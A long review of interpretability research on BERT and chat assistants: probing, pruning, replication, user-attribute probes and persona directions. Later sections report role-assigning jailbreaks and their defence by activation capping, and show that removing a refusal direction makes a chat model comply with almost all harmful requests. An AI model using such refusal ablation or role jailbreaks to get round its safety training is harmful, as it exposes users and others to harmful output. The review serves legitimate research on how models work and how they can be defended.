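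Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared both kinds of intervention on sentences like this one. They trained separate probes to check two things. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed or removed the subject's number. Selectivity measures how well it preserved something else, in this case the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). They combine the two as

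reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 would score 0.64. The formula gives a low score to an intervention that fails badly on either measure, such as one that is perfectly selective because it does nothing.

No method was reliable in every layer, but methods that changed the grammatical number were more reliable than those that removed it. The more reliable methods also had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. This is encouraging, because we would not expect an effect caused mainly by damage to grow as interventions became cleaner. The comparison included only two removal methods, INLP and an alternative called RLACE, so the result does not directly apply to LEACE. The checks are also probes themselves, so they can miss information in a form they cannot detect.

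Another approach changes the input instead of the vectors. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) hide one word and measure how much BERT's predictions for another word change, much as Wu and colleagues did to build parse trees. In "I was so happy that I won that I smiled", "so" belongs with the second "that". BERT-large linked "so" most strongly to the correct "that" in 96.8% of such sentences, though the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 31 sentences. This is causal evidence that BERT's output depends on the correct word even when a similar word is closer, but it does not identify which part of the network is responsible.

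### Pruning attention heads

Researchers can also remove parts of the model itself. If BERT depends on a head that links verbs to their objects, deleting that head should make its performance worse. The results of such studies seem to conflict.

In 2019, Voita and colleagues added a gate to each attention head in the encoder of an English–Russian translation model. They continued training with a penalty for open gates, which gradually removed the least useful heads. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The heads that lasted longest mostly had recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or to a grammatically related one.

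Michel and colleagues pruned heads in the same year without retraining the model. They estimated a head's importance as

I = E |∂L/∂ξ|

where L is the model's error and ξ is a number that multiplies the head's output, normally 1. A head is important if a small change in ξ would change the error a lot. By removing the least important heads first, they could delete about 40% of the heads in a fine-tuned BERT before performance noticeably declined. The figure for a translation model was about 20%.

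In 2020, Prasanna and colleagues pruned both heads and feed-forward networks from BERT models fine-tuned on the GLUE tasks. The remaining parts did well, but which parts survived varied with the random starting point of fine-tuning, and the surviving heads were not notable for meaningful attention patterns. Even the parts that looked least useful did well after retraining.

One study found that heads with linguistic functions were the most important, and another found no such connection. The studies used different models and tasks, which partly explains the disagreement. Translation may require identifying which word is the object, while a model may be able to do a GLUE task using shortcuts that involve no grammar. Retraining also matters, because it lets the remaining heads take over the functions of the removed ones.

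If two heads both link verbs to their objects, deleting either one will have little effect, and both will seem unnecessary. This redundancy may be why Kovaleva and colleagues could disable single heads with so little loss in performance. Pruning can show that a task does not need a particular head while the others are present, but not that BERT makes no use of what the head does.

### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

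In 2023, Chen and colleagues avoided some of this redundancy by intervening while BERT was still learning. They trained BERT-base from scratch and tracked how well its heads linked grammatically related words. This ability appeared abruptly early in training, while the model's prediction error fell steeply. Its scores on grammar tests improved soon afterwards.

The timing alone could be a coincidence, so Chen and colleagues trained other copies of BERT with a penalty for attention between grammatically related words. The penalty applied to every attention head, so none could compensate for the others. These copies did not develop normal grammatical abilities, and the researchers conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for these abilities.

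This is some of the strongest evidence that the patterns in BERT's attention matter. But related words also carry a lot of information about each other's meaning, and the penalty made that information harder to pass on too. The experiment concerns how BERT learns grammar, so a fully trained model might depend less on these heads. Briefly suppressing syntactic attention and then allowing it produced a better model, which suggests that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies early in training.

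### Do probe scores predict performance on grammar tests?

If probes measure knowledge that models use, models with higher probe scores should do better on tests of grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) checked this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including several relatives of BERT, such as RoBERTa, but not BERT itself.

They trained three kinds of probe to recover parse trees, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and applied each model's best one to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP. They then tested whether the probe's score predicted how often the model preferred the acceptable sentence in a pair. For the structural probe, a score 10 points higher went with a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.117). The probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models. The score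 of a probe that also had to get the direction of each link right explained none.

Of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, only pronoun agreement showed a significant relationship with any of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that even this is meaningful. They also trained a control probe to recover similarities between static word vectors, a task unrelated to sentence structure, and its score predicted performance on irregular word forms.

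To choose between "is" and "are", a model plausibly needs the link between the verb and its subject. The researchers also took four difficult sets of sentence pairs and checked, pair by pair, whether the probe found the crucial link in the same cases where the model chose the right sentence. In three of the sets, the two results matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as if they were unrelated.

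These findings make it hard to use a probe score to measure a model's grammar, but they are weaker evidence that models ignore the structure that probes find. With 32 models, the study could miss a modest relationship. A model may also solve many BLiMP pairs without a full parse tree, and a probe may miss structure that the model uses in another form. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so their study cannot settle whether the models use the trees.

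A positive correlation would not show that a model uses the knowledge either. Rozner and colleagues found that among eight models trained on small amounts of text, those that handled unusual constructions better also did better on general benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.78. But a better-trained model is likely to do better at both.

The 2026 review by Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch across the literature. Probing studies had an overall success rate of 85%, with little difference between areas of grammar, but models do clearly better on BLiMP's agreement pairs than on several phenomena that also involve meaning. Graichen and colleagues take this as further evidence that successful probing is not a reliable measure of how well a model represents or uses grammar.

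The review's way of recording results may exaggerate the contrast. It classifies each probing study as a success, a failure or mixed, so a probe that narrowly beats its baseline can count the same as a nearly perfect one. BLiMP scores are percentages, which can show much smaller differences. The review classified its 140 studies of internal mechanisms in a similarly broad way, and they also show little difference between areas of grammar, with 79% reporting clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

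## Do the findings hold for other copies of BERT, newer models and other languages?

Most of the experiments described so far, including the interventions, used one of a few sets of weights that Google trained once and released. A finding about those weights might hold for any model trained in the same way, or it might be an accident of a single training run. Even a finding that holds for every copy of BERT might not hold for an autoregressive model with 8 billion parameters, or for a model trained on Turkish.

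### Pre-training BERT again

In pre-training, the parameters start as random numbers and the training examples come in random order. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT-base that differ only in these two respects. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

On most GLUE tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the copies. However, it beat all 25 at recognising questions with the same meaning, and did worse than the copies at finding answers in SQuAD passages. Differences in training may partly explain this. The exact text used to train the original was not available, and the copies trained on full-length inputs from the start, whereas the original trained mostly on short ones. The published weights seem fairly typical, though not perfectly representative, of what the training procedure produces.

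Copies of BERT with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in gender bias. Sellam and colleagues trained a classifier on each copy's vectors to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. For each copy, they correlated the bias for each occupation with US statistics on how many men and women do that job. Accuracy varied little between copies (62.6 ± 1.2%), but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.7. A researcher with only one copy could have reported that BERT has almost no gender bias of this kind or a strong one, depending on the copy.

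To separate real effects from luck, the researchers propose a procedure called the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Draw 25 copies at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw a set of test items in the same way.
3. Average the drawn copies' scores on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the bias study). The spread of the averages shows how uncertain the result is.

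They used it to test whether training BERT on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns reduces the bias. Giving each copy some extra training on such text lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). Training new copies on it from scratch lowered the correlation further, to 0.19, but this additional drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The same drop would have looked convincing (p = 0.005) if they had resampled only the copies and kept the 60 occupations fixed.

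This case study does not cover grammar, but earlier results suggest that some findings about grammar hold across models. Clark and colleagues found a head that links objects to verbs in BERT-base, and Htut and colleagues found one in BERT-large, which was trained separately. The head's number may differ between models, though. The heads in a layer have the same design and start with random weights, so the same function could end up in any of them, and a claim about "head 10 in layer 8" applies only to one set of weights.

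### Fine-tuning the same BERT again

Fine-tuning also introduces randomness. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the published BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether the first of two sentences implies the second. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples.

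On new MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test made of sentences on which common shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence with the same words. It fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66%.

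Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scored 0% was applying the shortcut every time. Even the best model did only modestly better than guessing. The shortcut seldom gives the wrong answer on MNLI, so the usual test didn't reveal these differences, and training on it did little to favour one strategy over the other.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models using the shortcut and those that relied more on syntax had settled in separate basins. Basins here are low areas in a landscape that researchers often use to picture training, where each location is a different setting of the parameters and the height is the model's error. Training moves downhill until it settles in one of them.

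All 100 models started from identical pre-trained weights, so a probe for syntax would have given them all the same score before fine-tuning. That score could not have predicted which models would later use syntactic information. This is another reason not to infer a fine-tuned model's behaviour from a probe of the base model.

Variation also depends on model size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one. Much of the base model's variation came from the choice of test sentences. The runs that did best on one set of sentences were only 0.09 points better than average on another. With unlimited test data, the estimated standard deviations would be 0.21 points for the base model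 and 2.08 for the large one. A one-point difference between two fine-tuned copies of BERT-large is therefore within the normal variation between runs.

Some older results are far too large to be explained by chance variation between fine-tuning runs. For example, when Devlin and colleagues restricted BERT-base to the words to the left of each position, its accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell by nine points.

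### Newer and larger models

Graichen and colleagues found that studies of syntax in autoregressive models almost never use probing unless they combine it with other internal methods, so direct replications of the BERT studies are valuable. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models layer by layer, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They tested several of the recent models in both their base versions and versions trained to follow instructions.

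The probes had to identify two properties of a word. One was its lemma, or dictionary form, which is "walk" for "walked". The other was its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The main results were similar across the models:

- A linear probe usually identified 80 to 100% of lemmas in the first layers and fewer in later ones. The drop was steepest in DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, from about 90 to 30%. Pythia, an autoregressive model with 6.9 billion parameters, lost much less.
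- A linear probe identified 90 to 100% of inflections in English at every layer.

The first result fits the older finding that BERT's lower layers contain the most information about the word itself. Probes with a hidden layer recovered more of the lemmas in later layers, so the information may still be there but harder to extract. But these probes were less selective on control tasks, as Hewitt and Liang had found with ELMo, and may have learned some of the answers in their own training rather than extracting them from BERT.

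English usually marks tense and number in the spelling, so a vector that identifies the word "walked" already contains the past tense before the first layer. The flat curve for inflection therefore shows that the models preserve this information, but not that they work it out from context. Li and Subramani conclude that Transformers organise linguistic information in similar ways, but their evidence covers only two properties of single words, not parse trees, semantic roles or facts. The encoders they tested were versions of BERT and DeBERTa-v3, so the study also provides little evidence about more recent encoders.

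The middle layers are also useful in models other than BERT. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from each layer on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts into groups. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the average gain ranged from 2 to 16%. This held for BERT, autoregressive Transformers such as Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which is not a Transformer. One likely reason is that the last layer specialises in the model's training task, predicting words.

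What happens inside those middle layers differs more. Skean and colleagues measured how widely the vectors in a text spread out:

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction i. If four directions have equal shares, S is log 4, so the vectors effectively use four directions. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the vectors effectively use about 1.2 directions. S dropped sharply in the middle layers of autoregressive models but changed much less in BERT. Pythia and BERT differ in more than their training task, so this comparison alone cannot show that the task causes the difference. But Mamba and autoregressive models of images showed the same drop, which makes the training task a plausible cause.

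In the published version of *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to change a word's apparent inflection by adding a vector to its representation. In models that compress heavily, the intervention worked less well in the compressed layers, although probes there were still accurate. They judged success by a probe's classification, not by the text the model then produced.

Syntax may also appear in earlier layers in autoregressive models than in BERT. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues that found syntactic structure in the first third of GPT-2's layers, while Hewitt and Manning's probe did best slightly past the middle of BERT. The results may be compatible, because information can appear in early layers and become easier to read in later ones.

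Experiments on subject-verb agreement provide some causal evidence that a finding about BERT holds for a newer model. Lasri and colleagues showed in 2022 that BERT relies on a linear representation of number to make verbs agree with their subjects. Ferrando and Costa-Jussà found an agreement mechanism in Google's Gemma 2B in 2024. Graichen and colleagues report that, in that study, shifting the model's activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones reversed the number of the Spanish verb it predicted. BERT and Gemma 2B therefore both use a representation of number that researchers can find and change, although nobody has shown that the mechanisms are the same.

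### Other languages

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) probed a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT. Both roughly followed the order of tasks that Tenney and colleagues reported for English, but the most informative layers came earlier in the multilingual model. Information about parts of speech was also spread across the layers more than looking only at the best layer would suggest. The doubts about the pipeline therefore apply to other languages too.

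In Li and Subramani's study, lemmas were harder to identify from deeper layers in all six languages, but by different amounts. In Turkish, accuracy fell from 95 to 25%, while in Russian it stayed at 60 to 80% or higher. Turkish builds words from long chains of suffixes, and its inflections were also the hardest to identify (85 to 92%). Some of the models had the same design and the same amount of training text in each language, so a shortage of text is probably not the whole explanation. The test sentences came from different collections, which may account for part of the gap.

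Graichen and colleagues compared many more languages by combining published accuracy scores for 113 of them in a mixed-effects regression. In simplified form, it is

accuracy = baseline + phenomenon + 0.018 × autoregressive + 0.065 × support + model + study + error

"Phenomenon" adjusts for the area of grammar, and "autoregressive" is 1 for autoregressive models and 0 for those that read in both directions. "Support" is a language's position on a scale of digital resources. Each step up the scale is associated with a gain of 6.5 percentage points, so languages three steps apart would differ by almost 20 points.

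The "model" and "study" terms give each model and each study its own baseline. Suppose one study uses easy sentences in two languages that are one step apart in support, and models score 95% in the better-supported language and 88% in the other. A second study uses hard sentences in only the less-supported language, and models score 60%. The simple averages for the two languages are 95% and 74%, a gap of 21 points. The regression can attribute much of the second study's low score to its hard sentences and rely more on the first study, where the gap is 7 points.

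The regression does not include the amount of training text in each language, the complexity of its grammar or how the tokenizer splits its words. Better-supported languages usually have more training text, which may well be the main reason for the gain, but the analysis cannot confirm this. The regression also has no separate baseline for each language, so it treats many scores from one language as independent evidence about the effect of support. Its standard error of 0.3 points is therefore probably too small.

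On BLiMP, autoregressive models scored about 9 points lower than models that read in both directions, after adjusting for training data. In this regression, which doesn't adjust for training data, they scored 1.8 points higher, with a standard error of 3, so there is no clear difference. The advantage of reading in both directions may be specific to BLiMP, or it may depend on adjusting for training data.

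### Findings about BERT and findings about Transformers

The replications suggest a different scope for each of these findings:

| Finding | What it describes | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which numbered head links objects to verbs | One pre-trained copy | Heads in a layer start out interchangeable |
| How closely pronoun choices follow gender statistics | One pre-trained copy | Correlations from 0.1 to 0.7 across 25 copies |
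| Whether a fine-tuned model notices that subject and object have swapped | One fine-tuning run | Accuracy from 0 to 66% across 100 runs |
| Little compression in the middle layers | Probably masked language models | Much stronger compression in autoregressive models |
| Lemmas easiest to read in early layers, inflection readable throughout | Transformers trained on text | Similar results in 25 models and six languages |
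| Middle layers more useful than the last | Language models more broadly | Also true of Mamba |

None of these replications tested BERT's factual knowledge or its trouble with negation, so it is harder to say whether those findings hold more widely. Both depend heavily on a model's training text and on how researchers question the model, so they are less likely than the results for lemmas and inflection to hold unchanged for a larger model trained on more text.

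## What have studies of dialogue models found so far?

Li and Subramani's comparison included models trained to follow instructions, but it tested only the form and identity of single words. Most studies of dialogue models examine other things, such as what a model represents about the conversation, the user and the character it plays. The earliest ones probed small systems that are now mainly of historical interest. Recent studies examine chat assistants and use interventions more often, so they give better evidence of which information a model uses.

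### The first probes of dialogue systems, 2020–2021

In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) tested recurrent networks and Transformers. Each model had an encoder that read the conversation so far and a decoder that wrote the next turn. The small models had about 14 million parameters and learned only from DailyDialog, a set of conversations from a website for learners of English. The large ones had about 70 million and trained on Wikipedia first.

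The probe was a two-layer MLP, and it had to identify:

- the type of answer a question calls for
- whether two turns agree, contradict each other or are unrelated
- what a turn does, such as asking for a taxi or thanking someone
- what the user wants over several turns, such as finding a restaurant
- what the user wants in a single request
- whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- the sentiment of a turn
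- the topic of the conversation

Saleh and colleagues gave the probe the average of the model's word vectors for the text, the output of the model's encoder, or both. For comparison, they also gave it averaged GloVe vectors, which are static word vectors trained separately from the dialogue models. The table shows the average accuracy across the eight tasks.

| Model | Word vectors (%) | Encoder output (%) | Both (%) | GloVe (%) |
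|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent with attention | 69.7 | 67.8 | 71.1 | 74.2 |
| Small Transformer | 74.7 | 60.7 | 74.3 | 74.2 |
| Large recurrent | 73.8 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| Large recurrent with attention | 74.0 | 74.0 | 75.9 | 74.5 |
| Large Transformer | 74.3 | 65.0 | 75.7 | 74.5 |

The information was harder to extract from the small Transformer's encoder than from the word vectors. The best large model beat GloVe by only 1.4 points, and about three quarters of that lead came from the topic task, which uses conversations from the same collection as the training data. On the pronoun task, every model did worse than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

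The researchers then retrained the models on conversations with the turns in random order. The average probe score changed by less than two points, so they concluded that the models make little use of the turn-taking structure of dialogue. But sentiment scores fell in all six models, by 2.5 to 6.8 points, while topic scores stayed the same or rose. Someone can identify a topic from the words in any order, but the sentiment of a turn may depend on what came before it. Shuffling also made the models worse at predicting the next turn. For the large recurrent model with attention, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between) rose from 16.5 to 19.6.

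The comparison with GloVe is a useful control, but the researchers averaged the Transformer's encoder outputs over many tokens before probing them, while its decoder could use each output separately. Mohebbi and colleagues found with BERT that averaging can hide information, so the encoder may have lost less than the Transformer's low scores suggest.

The same doubt applies to the next study. Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2020), in *How To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, proposed probes as an alternative to judging only the text that a model writes. They followed it with *Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information about the Task?* (2021), which compares five models with 11 to 41 million parameters. Their probe was linear, and they applied it both before and after training. These are some of its scores on conversations about booking hotels,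 taxis and restaurants, where 100 is perfect:

| What the probe had to identify | Recurrent with attention, untrained | Trained | Transformer, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current topic | 35.3 | 87.1 | 80.3 | 32.1 |
| Kinds of detail the user has given so far | 30.2 | 51.5 | 62.9 | 21.3 |
| Database query that should follow | 28.7 | 56.2 | 38.5 | 6.8 |
| Details the user has repeated | 64.2 | 64.9 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

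Training made most of this information easier to extract from the recurrent model and harder to extract from the Transformer. Yet the Transformer's replies were much closer to the human ones, with a BLEU score of 29.4 against the recurrent model's 15.7. Parthasarathi and colleagues suggest that recurrent models preserve information about the task better. But a Transformer that had lost information about the topic would be unlikely to produce the better replies, so training may instead have moved the information into individual tokens, where a probe on their average could not detect it.

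Today's assistants have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as the models in these studies, and most have no separate encoder, so the results are a poor guide to what assistants represent.

### How researchers find a direction for a trait

Many studies of chat assistants look for a direction, a vector that points from states of the model without some trait to states with it. The usual method is to subtract one average from another:

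v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

Here h is the model's vector at a chosen layer. Suppose, for illustration, that the trait is formality and the vectors have two entries.

| Answers | Vectors | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | (4, 1), (2, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Casual | (1, 0), (−1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Difference | | (3, 1) |

To measure the formality of a new answer, researchers project its vector onto this direction by taking the dot product and dividing by the direction's length. The formal mean has a projection of 3.5 and the casual mean 0.3. A new answer with the vector (1, 2) has a projection of 1.6, so it lies between them.

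To test whether the model uses the direction, they add some of it back while the model is writing:

h′ = h + λv

With λ = 0.5, the vector (1, 2) becomes (2.5, 2.5) and its projection rises to 3.2. Researchers call this steering, and if the direction controls formality, it should make the model's text more formal.

This calculation, like the methods that erase a property using averages, can pick up a correlated property, such as length if the formal answers in the sample are also longer. Steering provides stronger evidence when the text changes as predicted and stays fluent, and when a random push of the same size does not produce the same change.

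### What a chat model represents about the user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a "user model" in LLaMa2Chat-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model, by probing for the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They could not find suitable real conversations with these labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with imagined users. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 classify the users' attributes from the text. Its answers matched the labels in 88% of conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not reliably classify education.

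To read an attribute, the researchers added an unfinished chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained a linear probe on the vector of its last token. On new synthetic conversations, these probes were right 94 to 98% of the time. The unfinished message prompts the model to work out the answer, so this result does not establish that the model represents the attribute in an ordinary conversation. A second set of probes, which used the end of the user's last message instead, was right 91 to 96% of the time, which is better evidence that it does.

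Chen and colleagues take the general rise in accuracy with depth as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text, but this is weak evidence. The added message always ends with the same word, so before the first layer that word's vector contains nothing about the user. Accuracy has to rise as attention brings in information, even if that information is only which words the user chose. Comparing the probes with a classifier that saw only the user's words would be more useful.

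The intervention is more convincing. For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards opposite values of the attribute to get two answers to each question, then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the values. When the steering directions came from the second set of probes, GPT-4 was right for 93 to 100% of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The first set of probes read attributes slightly better but steered less well, and GPT-4 was right for 80 to 93% of questions.

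Some effects were harmful. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

These tests show that the directions can change answers, but not how much LLaMa2Chat normally relies on them. The researchers chose the strength of the push by trying it on a few other questions, and the push may have moved the model further than any real conversation would. GPT-4 judged whether an answer fitted a kind of user, so an answer full of stereotypes would count as a success.

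The researchers then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. This is weak evidence that the probes work on real users, because always guessing an adult woman with a degree would have been right about 86% of the time (assuming the two oldest participants were under 65). All 19 participants had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Beating that guess would have been difficult, though, since the dashboard had to start from "unknown".

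In a more informative error, the dashboard displayed a male participant as female, and the chatbot kept recommending dresses to him. This suggests that the probe accurately measured how the model represented the user, even though that representation was wrong.

### Directions for character traits

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to the assistant's own character. Its method starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and finds a direction for it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that these directions can be used to steer the trait and to detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning. The directions only cover traits someone has thought to describe, so they don't show how the model's usual character relates to the others it can play.

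Lu and colleagues tried to map those characters in three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. With the help of another model, they listed 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model then picked out the answers that did not play the role, and the researchers dropped them.
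3. They averaged the model's middle-layer vectors over all the words of the remaining answers to get a vector for the role.
4. They did the same for the model's default character, and subtracted the average of the vectors for fully played roles. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant near the consultant end. The Assistant Axis pointed roughly the same way. The models were much less alike in their other main directions.

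A bard and a consultant also write differently, so the axis could partly measure style, but steering experiments suggest that it measures more than that. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It replied that it was a language model developed in China, but when they steered it away from the assistant, it replied that it had been born in São Paulo. Strong steering also made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, which is consistent with style being part of the axis.

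The researchers then tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks assigned the model a harmful role and drew harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the role. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers, usually by making the model redirect the question rather than refuse. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

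Constant steering changes every answer, so Lu and colleagues also tried a milder method, activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has a length of 1. In the formality example, with τ = 2, capping would move the vector (1, 2) to about (1.4, 2.1), raising its projection from 1.6 to 2, and would leave a vector with a projection of 3 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The researchers tried many settings and chose the best on these same tests, so the results would probably be a little worse on new ones.

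Distance from the assistant also predicts harmful answers imperfectly. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at only 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon.

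The three models are open, were used without reasoning, and are not among the strongest available. The main directions of the roles' vectors also explained only 19 to 34% of the variation inside the models during ordinary chat answers. Much of the rest probably concerns the content and grammar of the text.

### Speakers and earlier turns

In a dialogue, a model has to keep track of who wrote what. Ackerman and Panickssery studied one part of this in 2024, using the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. According to Lu and colleagues, they found a vector that is more active when the model correctly recognises its own writing. Adding or removing the vector could make the model claim or deny that it had written a text. This is evidence that the vector affects the model's answers about who wrote a text, but recognising a piece of writing is a different task from remembering who wrote each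 turn in a conversation.

A model also has to keep following the instructions it was given at the start of the conversation. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that models given a character to play drifted from it within a few turns. They attributed this to "attention decay", a fall in attention to the opening instructions. The studies of BERT's SEP token showed that attention weights do not measure how much a token contributes, so the fall in attention is only a partial explanation.

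Lu and colleagues tracked the default assistant in the same way. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The assistant stayed close to its usual position in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in those that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. This happened in all three models studied, and with three different models playing the user.

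To find out why, the researchers tried to predict the assistant's position from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous turn. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

One of their conversations fits this account. Qwen's position dropped when a prompt told it to play an information broker involved in insider trading. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought the position back to its usual range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

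However, a user's latest message usually responds to the earlier conversation, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect of the message is hard to separate from the effect of the conversation before it. A cleaner test would keep the last message the same and change the earlier turns. Subject matter also complicates the comparison, because a checklist for testing software and a reply to someone in distress call for different language. A lower position may therefore partly reflect what the user asked for rather than a change of character.

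### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can show which of these representations came from pre-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, comparing each base model with the finished Instruct version and with an intermediate version trained only on examples of good responses.

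The researchers first looked for where the models store facts. They had Llama classify a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then ran the false statement again, replacing the vector for one word at one layer with the corresponding vector from the true statement. If the answer shifted towards "true", that layer and word mattered to the fact. The resulting maps for the base and Instruct models had correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

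The maps agree slightly less than they appear to, because the researchers set the lower half of the values on each map to zero. Even then, the maps differed at single points by up to half of the scale. When the researchers moved vectors between the models, those from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

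They next calculated a direction for truth from sets of true and false statements, and found that it barely changed in post-training. A probe built from the base model's direction classified the Instruct model's vectors with 81 to 99% accuracy, within four percentage points of a probe built from the Instruct model itself. The researchers always tested on a different kind of statement from those used to find the direction, which makes it less likely that the probe had learned a pattern in the wording. The base model's direction also worked about as well as the Instruct model's own for flipping the Instruct model's answers between "true" and "false". The model therefore uses the information about truth that its vectors contain, at least for short, unambiguous statements.

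Refusal was different. Du and colleagues found a direction for it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed it from the Instruct model's vectors while the model answered harmful requests, and added it while the model answered harmless ones. These are the results for Llama:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
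|---|---|---|
| No change | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct model | 1 | 100 |
| Intermediate model | 36 | 98 |
| Base model | 95 | 8 |

The Instruct model's own direction controls its refusals almost completely, while the base model's direction has little effect on them. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the direction for refusal. But the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this to 17%. The direction found in the base model may represent something other than refusal, such as the difference in subject between the two sets of requests. If so, its small effect on the Instruct model does not show that post-training changed an existing mechanism for refusal.

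The Assistant Axis seems to exist partly before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Base models do not take turns, so they gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Lu and colleagues suggest that post-training builds the assistant mainly from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and later adds other associations, such as being an AI.

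They also found that the main directions among roles were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma. This is weaker evidence because both versions processed the same answers written by the post-trained version. The base model evidently represents the differences between those texts in a similar way, but it may not use the same directions when it writes as a character itself.

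Training may also change other behaviour without removing the older mechanism. According to Du and colleagues, a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues found that a model trained to prefer non-toxic answers kept the vectors that promote toxic text but learned to bypass them.

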